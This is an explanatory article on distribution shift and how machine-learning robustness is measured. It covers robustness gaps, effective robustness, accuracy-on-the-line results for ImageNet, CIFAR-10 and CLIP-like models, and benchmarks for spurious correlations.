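# Measuring how machine-learning models perform on shifted and unseen inputs

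## What distribution shift is and what a robustness score compares

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later test or use it on. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays may learn from one hospital's scanners and then receive images from another's. Its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right, often falls when that happens, and researchers have devised many ways to quantify the drop. These scores measure different things, and two reasonable ones can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

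### Distributions and loss

Each example in supervised learning pairs an input x (the X-ray) with a correct answer y (pneumonia or no pneumonia). A data distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every such pair. A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction: in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in a temperature forecast perhaps the number of degrees by which it missed. The expected loss of a model f under P is

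R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows P.

This is the average loss over all pairs P can produce, weighted by their probability. Nobody has all of P, so people average the loss over a finite sample. Under the 0-or-1 loss, that average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes how models are usually trained and tested. Developers collect data and split them at random into training and test sets. The model learns from the training data, and its average loss on the held-out test data estimates how well it will do on further data of the same kind. After release, the model receives data from a deployment distribution, which can drift over time. The model's own predictions can also alter that distribution, for instance when people learn what a lender's software rewards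 and change their behavior. The random split makes the training and test distributions match, but nothing ensures that the deployment distribution matches them.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the training and test distributions over pairs (x, y). Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). The label OOD gives little information without a description of how the distributions differ.

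### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs x and answers y can be written as P(x)P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. It can also be written as P(y)P(x | y), where P(y) is how often each answer occurs and P(x | y) is how likely each input is for a given answer. The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes. The first three examples below come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

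| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The answer that goes with an input | A classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons |
| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | What inputs look like, given the answer | A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay as they were |
| Concept shift | The answer that goes with an input | Often the inputs | The name for a soft drink differs from one part of the United States to the next |
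| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups in the mixture | The data within each group | A speech recogniser built mostly on adult callers goes to work in a school |

Label shift can change the probability of a label for a given input, even though P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. If 1% of the population is ill, a person with the symptom has about a 7% chance of having the disease. If 10% is ill, the chance is 47%. For this reason, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses "concept shift" only for cases in which P(x | y) and P(y | x) both change, which excludes a change in prevalence alone.

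For subpopulation shift, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the training distribution as a weighted sum of K group distributions, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), and the shifted distribution as Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). Only the weights differ, so a model's average loss can rise even if its loss on each group stays the same.

These types are idealised and real shifts mix them, but some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. In the textbook chapter's example, every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", while the pictures stay the same. A previously perfect classifier would then get every picture wrong. Nothing in the inputs would reveal the change, and no test score rules it out.

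### Support and what "unseen" means

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. In a continuous distribution, every single point has probability zero, so Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, count a point as part of the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability.

Inputs outside the training distribution's support make a task harder, and they also leave no original relation between input and answer to compare against. Suppose a model of electricity demand learned from days between 0 and 30 °C and now faces a day of 38 °C. The training distribution doesn't determine how temperature relates to demand at 38 °C, so the question of whether that relation has changed has no answer there. Chen and Xia prove more generally that where the new data extend beyond the old support, the usual measure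 of concept shift, an average disagreement between old and new answers, can take arbitrary values. They instead pair new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the answers across each pair. This gives a definite number, but it depends on what counts as near.

A fully unseen regime consists of conditions outside the support of the training data. A partially unseen regime consists of conditions that training data cover thinly, or of known factors in combinations that the data lack. The textbook chapter has a sad example of a missing combination. A start-up wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, found healthy older men hard to recruit, and took its healthy samples from university students. The data contained older men and healthy people but hardly any healthy older men, who were the people the test had to tell apart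 from the sick. (A missing combination can itself lie outside the support, strictly speaking. "Partially" marks that training covered each ingredient.)

Whether an input counts as unseen depends on the training set. Blurred and noisy pictures were new to models that learned only from the clean photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Today's image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection and easily found blur, noise and compression damage like that in the standard tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports the same problem with sketches and other renditions. Models trained on subsets of the web data that lacked the tested style still had the old difficulties. A model may therefore score well on blurred pictures because it was trained on similar ones.

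Whether test data counts as shifted also depends on how one describes the data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 tasks in which they removed a group of materials from training and tested on that group. In one task, the models trained on compounds of up to four elements and were tested on compounds of five or more. Every test compound was new by element count, but 92% of them lay in regions of the model's learned features that the training data covered well. When the researchers withheld oxygen compounds in one database, 87% of those compounds fell outside the covered region, where the predictions explained almost none of the variation. The description by learned features also depends on the researchers' choices, because the region's boundary rests on a two-dimensional projection and a density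 cut-off that they set. Density tracked error only loosely, but this description predicted success and failure much better than the element count did.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its method. It applies a "characterization function" to about 45,000 recorded driving scenes. The function might count irrelevant road users, score danger to the car or summarise the shape of the roads. A splitting rule then withholds from training the scenes at one end or corner of the resulting scale, so the same scene can be training material under one function and unseen under another.

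### Sensitivity and robustness

Sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when the inputs change, while robustness is whether its performance stays acceptable. If a task requires a score of 90%, a model that drops from 99% to 94% is somewhat sensitive but still robust enough. A model that drops from 55% to 54% is hardly sensitive, but its score was too low for the task even before the inputs changed.

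Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness spells out what "acceptable" requires. Something (usually performance in deployment) is robust to something else (say, the type of scanner) within a stated range of changes and up to a stated tolerance. A claim that omits the range or the tolerance has no definite meaning. The tolerance limits the change in performance, so the 55% model would technically meet the definition, but they exclude it by requiring that a robust model already work under training conditions.

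A stable score can hide a good deal of movement. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, ran a robot-control model on four simulated household tasks, 20 episodes each, and repeated every episode from the same starting state and random seed with a single thing altered. When they turned the outside camera by up to 2 degrees, the success rate did not change. Yet 8 of the 80 episodes changed outcome: four successes became failures and four failures became successes. The drop in success rate depends only on the difference,

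drop = (successes lost − successes gained) / number of episodes,

so the two cancelled. Under the heaviest blur 59 episodes changed, all for the worse, and there the score and the sensitivity told the same story. It would be wrong to read the four gains as the camera turn helping. Episodes on the edge between success and failure may flip at almost any disturbance.

The distinction seems to matter more in some practical settings than in others. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) mainly measures whether a model's outputs stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and reports that score-based measures showed similar trends. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that task scores such as accuracy lack a theoretical justification as measures of robustness. That objection is strong for anyone who wants stable behaviour, but someone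 who only needs a certain rate of right answers can accept changes in individual answers if as many become right as become wrong.

### The choices behind a score

Every robustness score compares a model's performance on reference data with its performance on shifted data, using some loss and some rule for combining the results. The evaluator chooses both datasets, the loss and the rule, and each choice can change the score.

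The size of a measured drop in accuracy depends on the reference data. If a model scores 99% on its training data, 90% on fresh data of the same kind and 72% on shifted data, the drop is 27 points from the training score and 18 from the fresh-data score. The larger figure includes ordinary overfitting, which has nothing to do with the shift. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) measured the drop from training accuracy in its main analysis of small photographs, then repeated the analysis using clean test accuracy. The main pattern weakened but remained visible for several of the measures studied. Navarro and colleagues use a different reference for what they call stability, comparing against the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split of the same scenes.

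Both the kind and the severity of a shift matter, but a more severe shift does not always reduce performance more. In the robot experiments, camera turns of up to 6 degrees lowered success by 18.8 points, while turns of up to 10 degrees lowered it by 13.8 points.

The choice of loss can even determine whether a shift appears to harm or help a model. When Navarro and colleagues tested Wayformer, a model that predicts where road users will go, on scenes with many irrelevant road users masked out, its rate of missed predictions rose by 29%. Its rate of predicted collisions fell by 37%, probably because there were fewer road users left to collide with.

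A robustness score depends on how it combines results from different tasks or groups. Wang and colleagues weighted their four tasks equally and found that the largest displacement of the robot's starting position lowered performance by 26 points on average, but the drop was 55 points for rinsing a sink and 5 for pre-soaking a pan. Yu and colleagues observe that researchers usually report worst-group performance on data sets for subpopulation shift but mean performance over all test items on other collections, so the two kinds of results can't be compared directly.

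### Four simple measures and two invented models

Here a₀ is accuracy on the original test set and a₁ is accuracy on the shifted one. The level is a₁. The robustness gap is a₀ − a₁, in percentage points. The share of accuracy retained is a₁ / a₀, and some papers report its complement, the relative drop, as the "performance drop rate". The growth of error is (1 − a₁) / (1 − a₀), the factor by which the error rate grows.

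Suppose model A falls from 90% to 72%, and model B from 75% to 66%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level on shifted data | 72% | 66% | A |
| Robustness gap | 18 points | 9 points | B |
| Accuracy retained | 80% | 88% | B |
| Growth of error | 2.8 times | 1.36 times | B |

B has the better result in three of the four rows, but it is still the worse model to use on either data set or any mixture of them. If a share s of the inputs is shifted, A scores 90 − 18s and B scores 75 − 9s. These scores are equal only at s = 1.67, and s cannot exceed 1. Navarro and colleagues write that "a weak predictor can degrade little simply because it had little to lose". For example, a program that guesses at random among ten answers retains 100% of its accuracy under nearly any shift.

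The gap is still useful because it measures how much performance a model loses under the shift. It also gives some indication of how the models might perform under a more severe one. If the harm to both models grew in proportion to the shift's severity, they would both score 60% under a shift 1.67 times as severe, and B would lead beyond that. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses a bound of this proportional kind, in which a "fragility measure" caps how fast expected loss may grow per unit of distance between distributions. An upper bound doesn't predict the actual loss, however, and the camera results above are a reason not to assume that harm grows in proportion to severity.

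The relative measures can also rank models differently. A model whose accuracy falls from 99% to 97% keeps 98% of its accuracy, but its errors triple. A model that falls from 60% to 54% keeps only 90% of its accuracy, but its errors grow by a factor of just 1.15. Error growth is more informative when baseline accuracy is very high and each mistake has serious consequences. It changes little when baseline accuracy is low.

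It makes sense to report two scores, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) does. One measures the overall gain in accuracy from a new training method, and the other measures how close accuracy on shifted data comes to accuracy on the original data. Another approach, effective robustness, compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the trend across other models.

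### Sampling error

All of these figures come from finite samples. The standard error of an accuracy a on n independent items is √(a(1 − a)/n), and for a gap between two separate sets the squared errors add. With 1,000 items in each set, model A's gap has a standard error of

√(0.90 × 0.10/1000 + 0.72 × 0.28/1000) ≈ 0.017,

and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of about 3.3 points either way. A's gap of 18 points could plausibly be anything from 14.7 to 21.3. B's accuracies lie nearer the middle of the scale, where samples vary more, so its 9 points carry about 4.0 either way. Precision is expensive: to pin A's gap down to within one point would take roughly 11,200 items in each set.

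Pairing helps when the shifted items are altered copies of the originals, because then only items whose outcome changes add noise. For the robot with the turned camera, 8 of 80 episodes changed outcome and the measured drop was zero, with an interval of about 7 points either way. Two unrelated sets of 80 would give an interval of nearly 14 points either way. Even with pairing, the true loss could still be several points. Image benchmarks can be more precise because they can include many more items. Li, Klein and colleagues made over 130,000 distorted pictures so that a difference of 3% between two models would be statistically significant.

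Such intervals account only for random sampling variation within the two sets. If the shifted X-rays all came from one hospital, adding more from that hospital would narrow the interval around its gap but would not reduce uncertainty about the gap at another hospital.

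## Scoring many models on original and newly collected test sets

The most direct way to measure a model's accuracy on new data is to collect some, label it and count the model's correct answers. The difference between this accuracy and the model's accuracy on the original test set is its robustness gap. Researchers who score hundreds of models on the same two test sets can also compare their gaps. In image recognition, the results have often been regular enough to predict a model's accuracy on one test set from its accuracy on the other.

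### Collecting ImageNet and CIFAR-10 again

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing models on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. They had also tuned their models against those images, so some of the published progress might not have carried over to new ones. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets using the original methods in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

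They broke the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ into parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)],

where D and D′ are the distributions behind the two sets. L(S) − L(D) reflects tuning on the test set, which makes the measured error too low. L(D) − L(D′) is the effect of any difference between the distributions, and L(D′) − L(S′) is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 new pictures, sampling error comes to about one point either way.

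For CIFAR-10, the team selected images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and matched the original test set's keywords within each class. Two graduate students labelled the images, a job that paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team took images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, picked the images that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each image. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet set, ImageNetV2, had 10,000.

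| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Gap | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 and 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 and 31 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 and 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early deep network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 and 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line fitted the CIFAR-10 results well:

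new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 points.

For ImageNet the slope was 1.11, meaning that each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original test images came with a gain of about 1.11 points on the new ones. If researchers had increasingly fitted their models to the original images, the later, more accurate models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. As Recht and colleagues point out, the slope doesn't exclude a form of overfitting that affects all models about equally, but it makes a difference between the distributions the more likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

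A further experiment showed how small that difference could be. The team built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, varying how often the workers had picked each picture, and reviewed all three by hand to remove wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
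| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The size of the drop, and even whether there was one, depended on which correctly labelled pictures the team kept. Accuracy varied by about 14 points with this choice, roughly as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks they tested, apart from AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. The workers' choices don't fully explain the drop. They picked the original ImageNet pictures 71% of the time, slightly less often than the matched new ones, yet models did far worse on the new ones. People don't seem to have the same trouble. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, average human accuracy barely differed between the hardest old and new pictures.

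### Why the accuracies might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of the straight line, though not as the true explanation. Suppose every picture has a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and the model gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. This is the same as adding a standard normal error to τ and asking whether the sum stays below s. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the sum is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The model's accuracy is therefore

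a = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of an accuracy, Φ⁻¹(a), undoes the curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale accuracy is a straight-line function of skill. That holds for both test sets, so eliminating s gives

Φ⁻¹(a₁) = u Φ⁻¹(a₀) + v,

with u = √((σ₀² + 1)/(σ₁² + 1)) and v = (μ₀ − μ₁)/√(σ₁² + 1). If the new pictures are harder on average but no more varied, u is 1 and every model moves down by the same distance.

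The published CIFAR-10 figures come close to this. On the probit scale, the best network falls from 2.14 to 1.70 and random features fall from 1.06 to 0.62, a loss of about 0.45 in both cases. The other five models in the main CIFAR-10 table lose between 0.42 and 0.47. Yet the best network looks four times as robust as random features when measured by the robustness gap, and less robust when measured by the growth of error, since its errors multiply by 2.8 and those of random features by 1.9. Recht and colleagues interpreted the slope above 1 as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy, but for these CIFAR-10 models, that improvement mostly comes from measuring in percentage points.

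### Where the line holds and where it breaks

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern across more than 3,000 trained models and a wider range of shifts. They plotted accuracy on the original and shifted test sets on a probit scale and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. The paper's title became the usual name for the pattern. A related pattern, agreement on the line, concerns how often two models give the same answer.

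| Original data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 | Pictures from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new places | 0.536 |
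| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

Where models' scores on the original and new test sets fell close to a line, almost no change to a model moved it off that line. Training longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the network's size moved models along it. Even old methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours lay on the same line as deep networks.

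Camelyon17, a hospital data set, was the clearest exception. It contains patches of tissue from breast-cancer patients, and models must tell whether each patch contains tumour. The shifted set comes from a hospital that is not in the training data and has its own staining and imaging procedures. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large after averaging each model over ten training runs. The original test score was therefore almost no help in choosing among these models for the new hospital.

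Miller and colleagues also proved a result that suggests when to expect a line. In their setting there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class form a round normal cloud with centre μy and spread σ in d dimensions. The shift moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to γσ. For a classifier that draws a flat boundary and doesn't depend on Δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

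|Φ⁻¹(a₁) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(a₀)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

The slope α/γ falls when the classes move closer together or when each class spreads out more. In many dimensions, a shift in a random direction has little effect on any particular classifier, so the right-hand side shrinks and the points move closer to a line.

The line should also fail when the assumptions don't hold. If the original clouds are stretched in some directions, adding noise that is equal in all directions changes their shape, and the argument no longer applies. The team tested this by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that it varied most in the directions where the images did, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Another assumption is that the model has no information about the direction of the shift, but a model pretrained on other data may have some. This only partly fits the pretraining results,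 because pretrained models followed their own line on the wildlife camera images but stayed on the common line on the satellite images.

The way a test set is built can also make the relationship between original and new accuracy nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that network's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A 20-point gain on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect only a slight general improvement.

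### Effective robustness

If original accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, a new training method can raise shifted accuracy just by making the model better overall. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate the two effects. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and fitted a line to the 78 models with standard training. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

ρ = a₁ − β(a₀).

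β(a₀) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. They fitted the line on a logit scale, which is close to the probit scale. The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer.

Suppose a line has slope 1 and intercept −0.6, and a model has 80% accuracy on the original set. The model's odds are 4 to 1, so its logit is 1.386. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.786, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 68.7% on the shifted set. If the model scores 74% there, its effective robustness is +5.3 points.

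A model can have high effective robustness and low accuracy. Measured against the same line, model A from the earlier table (90% falling to 72%) has an effective robustness of −11.2 points and model B (75% falling to 66%) has +3.8, although B is less accurate on both test sets. The range of possible values also depends on the model's accuracy on the original test set. A model that loses no accuracy under the shift scores +11.3 if it started at 80%, but only +1.6 if it started at 98%.

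This happened with real models too. Adversarially trained networks learn from images altered slightly to mislead them. Taori and colleagues tested some on short video clips, counting a clip as correct only if the network got its worst frame right. The networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one such set. But adversarial training also lowered their accuracy, and the ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored on average 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 trained without it. The team therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted data with a training method minus accuracy on the same data without it. A useful method should be positive on both measures.

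On re-collected test sets such as ImageNetV2, most robustness methods of that time left models on the trend line for standard models. The main exceptions at high accuracy were models trained on far more data than ImageNet, and their gains were small. One network trained using 300 million extra pictures cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another that used the same pictures was 0.23 points below the line, so a large data set wasn't enough by itself. Differences this small are comparable to the sampling error in any one model's score, but comparisons among the models are more precise because they were all tested on the same pictures.

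### Models with different training data

Effective robustness uses accuracy on the original test set to measure how well a model does on familiar data. This works when all the models learn from the same data. The measure became a problem with CLIP and similar models, which learn from captioned pictures on the web and can sort pictures into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet. These models scored far above the ImageNet line, and several research groups credited them with large gains in robustness.

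Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of reference test set can change which models look more robust. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a set of captioned pictures, and tested all of them on ImageNetV2. With ImageNet accuracy as the reference, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line. With accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures as the reference, the positions were mostly reversed. In each plot, the group that hadn't trained on the reference data looked more robust. The reference pictures were unfamiliar to that group, so its reference accuracy was low, and the line therefore predicted a low ImageNetV2 accuracy that was easy to exceed.

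Their remedy is to use both references at once. In place of a line they fit a plane,

logit β = w₁ logit(a) + w₂ logit(b) + c,

where a and b are the accuracies on the two reference sets, and effective robustness becomes the distance above the plane. To fit it they also trained models on mixtures of the two data sets in various proportions. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted sets: ImageNetV2, two sets of sketches and other renditions, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. LAION is another collection of captioned web pictures.

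| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | trained on ImageNet | −1.57 points | 0.07 |
| | CLIP-like, trained on YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | trained on ImageNet | −5.05 points | −0.02 |
| | CLIP-like, trained on LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 |

The advantage of the CLIP-like models nearly disappears. Part of this was inevitable, because the plane has an extra coefficient and the two reference scores together can be used to tell which data a model learned from, so the fit can account for a difference between the groups. A better test is the publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used in the fit. They averaged 22.6 points above the single-reference line but only 1.3 above the plane. On ImageNet-R, one of the sets of renditions, they were still 7.5 points above the plane.

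A CLIP-like model with an effective robustness of zero on sketches has the accuracy expected from its two reference scores, and it may still be the best choice for someone who needs to classify sketches. Effective robustness matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether the model's performance comes from the training method or the data, and here it suggests the data. This agrees with the earlier finding that models did poorly on styles missing from their web data.

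The method needs a reference set for every kind of training data, so nobody can apply it to a model whose training data is secret. Shi and colleagues also labelled their YFCC and LAION test pictures automatically, by matching captions with class names. They warn that the "shifted" sets may not be very new to a model trained on much of the web.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, address a similar problem in language models, where different tests rank the same models in contradictory orders. They give every model the same fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on material for the test before scoring it. This partly evens out differences in preparation, but it also makes the test familiar to every model, so the result measures how well a model can learn the task rather than how it copes with a shift.

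### Whether a result carries over to another test set

A test on new data is most useful if a good result on one shifted set makes a good result on the next more likely. The early evidence from images was mixed. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with their effective robustness on artificially corrupted images like those in ImageNet-C, and found a correlation of only 0.24. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted data. Accuracy on the two tended to rise together, but the relation depended heavily on the data sets.

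Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied the question in language models using natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. They fine-tuned models of several sizes from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, on a small number of examples (128 in the main results) from one of two data sets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested every model on the other data set and on six more. This table shows some of the results for the largest models after fine-tuning on SNLI, averaged over three runs. Guessing gives 50%.

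| Model | SNLI (original) | MNLI | SciTail | WNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 73.9% | 69.6% |

OPT did no better than chance on PAWS, although testing it only on MNLI would have suggested that it coped well with new data. The ranking of the models also changed with the dataset, with OPT leading by 16 points on SciTail and trailing by 20 on PAWS.

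These are differences between whole models, and a larger or generally better model may lead on many sets at once. To control for that, Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through fine-tuning and tested it at many checkpoints. For every shifted set d they fitted a curve f that predicts accuracy on that set from accuracy on the original one, and kept the remainder at each checkpoint t:

e(t) = accuracy on d at t − f(original accuracy at t).

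The remainder is effective robustness, measured across checkpoints of one model instead of across many models. The partial correlation between two shifted sets, which is the ordinary correlation between their remainders, had no stable sign, so a checkpoint that did better than expected on one set did not reliably do so on the other. The same pair of sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations consistently stronger.

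The study covers one task and very light fine-tuning, and its authors couldn't establish whether the earlier training data for OPT and OLMo2 included the test sets. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are similar, so they provide less independent information than their number suggests, and some of the changes of sign could be due to chance. The table of plain accuracies is probably more relevant to someone choosing between finished models. It shows that which model scores best can depend on which shifted set is used.

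### Benchmarks that don't penalise shortcuts

Researchers often attribute failures under shift to spurious correlations, patterns that help on the original data but don't hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows usually standing on grass and camels on sand. A model may learn to recognise the ground rather than the animal.

Many methods try to stop models from learning such shortcuts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods of this general kind on seven data sets under equal conditions and found that ordinary training did as well as the best of them. This result, together with accuracy on the line, led some researchers to think that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

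Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the data sets are at fault, because a shifted set can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut hurts the model's performance there. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, specifies that the misleading correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the shifted data.

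An invented case shows how weak is sufficient. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer for 80% of pictures everywhere, and the background gives it for 90% of the original pictures. A model follows the background for a share w of pictures and the shape for the rest, so its original accuracy is 80 + 10w. If the background is right for a share m of the shifted pictures, its accuracy there is

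80 + (100m − 80)w.

With m = 0.85, relying on the background raises accuracy on both sets, so models with different w form an upward-sloping line, and a model that ignores the background scores lowest. With m = 0.6, accuracy on the shifted set is 80 − 20w, and the line slopes down. The slope changes sign at m = 0.8, where the background is still right most of the time but is no more accurate than the shape. Models that use the shortcut will always score higher on a benchmark with m above 0.8, and that ranking is correct for data of that kind.

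According to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, a data set that can test for shortcuts should therefore not show a strong upward line, but most of the leading benchmarks do. This is a good reason not to use those benchmarks to judge methods for preventing shortcuts, but it doesn't show how common harmful shortcuts are. A move to a new camera or region may seldom make the background a less reliable cue than the animal, in which case ordinary training was the right choice. A data set without a strong line isn't necessarily a good test either. The wide scatter on Camelyon17 may come partly from having similar patches from the same slide, which reduces the effective size of the test set.

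### Reversals inside an average

A benchmark can have an upward line overall and still contain many cases where a shortcut does harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases. For each data set they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which of them got each shifted example right. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset of a given size S on which the correlation between original and shifted accuracy is as low as possible. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

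correlation + λ(S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the subset near the chosen size, and λ sets its strength. The team used some of the models to search for the subset and others to measure the final correlation.

| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
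| Tissue patches from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife pictures from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

In the X-ray task, the model decides whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. Original and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over all the shifted X-rays, but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000.

Three quarters of the data can go against the trend of the whole because a correlation measures how consistently two numbers move together, not how far they move. Suppose that, from the worst model to the best, accuracy on 77% of the X-rays falls from 70% to 68% while accuracy on the rest rises from 40% to 90%. Overall accuracy then rises from 63% to 73%. So even with a correlation of −0.60, the better models may have done only slightly worse on those 55,000 X-rays.

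The examples within each subset seem to have something in common. In the wildlife pictures, OODSelect kept bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared and left out those in the middle of a daylight picture, which look more like the training data. Among the X-rays, a category of less common lung-lining conditions made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. Random subsets kept the strong upward trend, so taking a smaller sample doesn't by itself cause the reversal.

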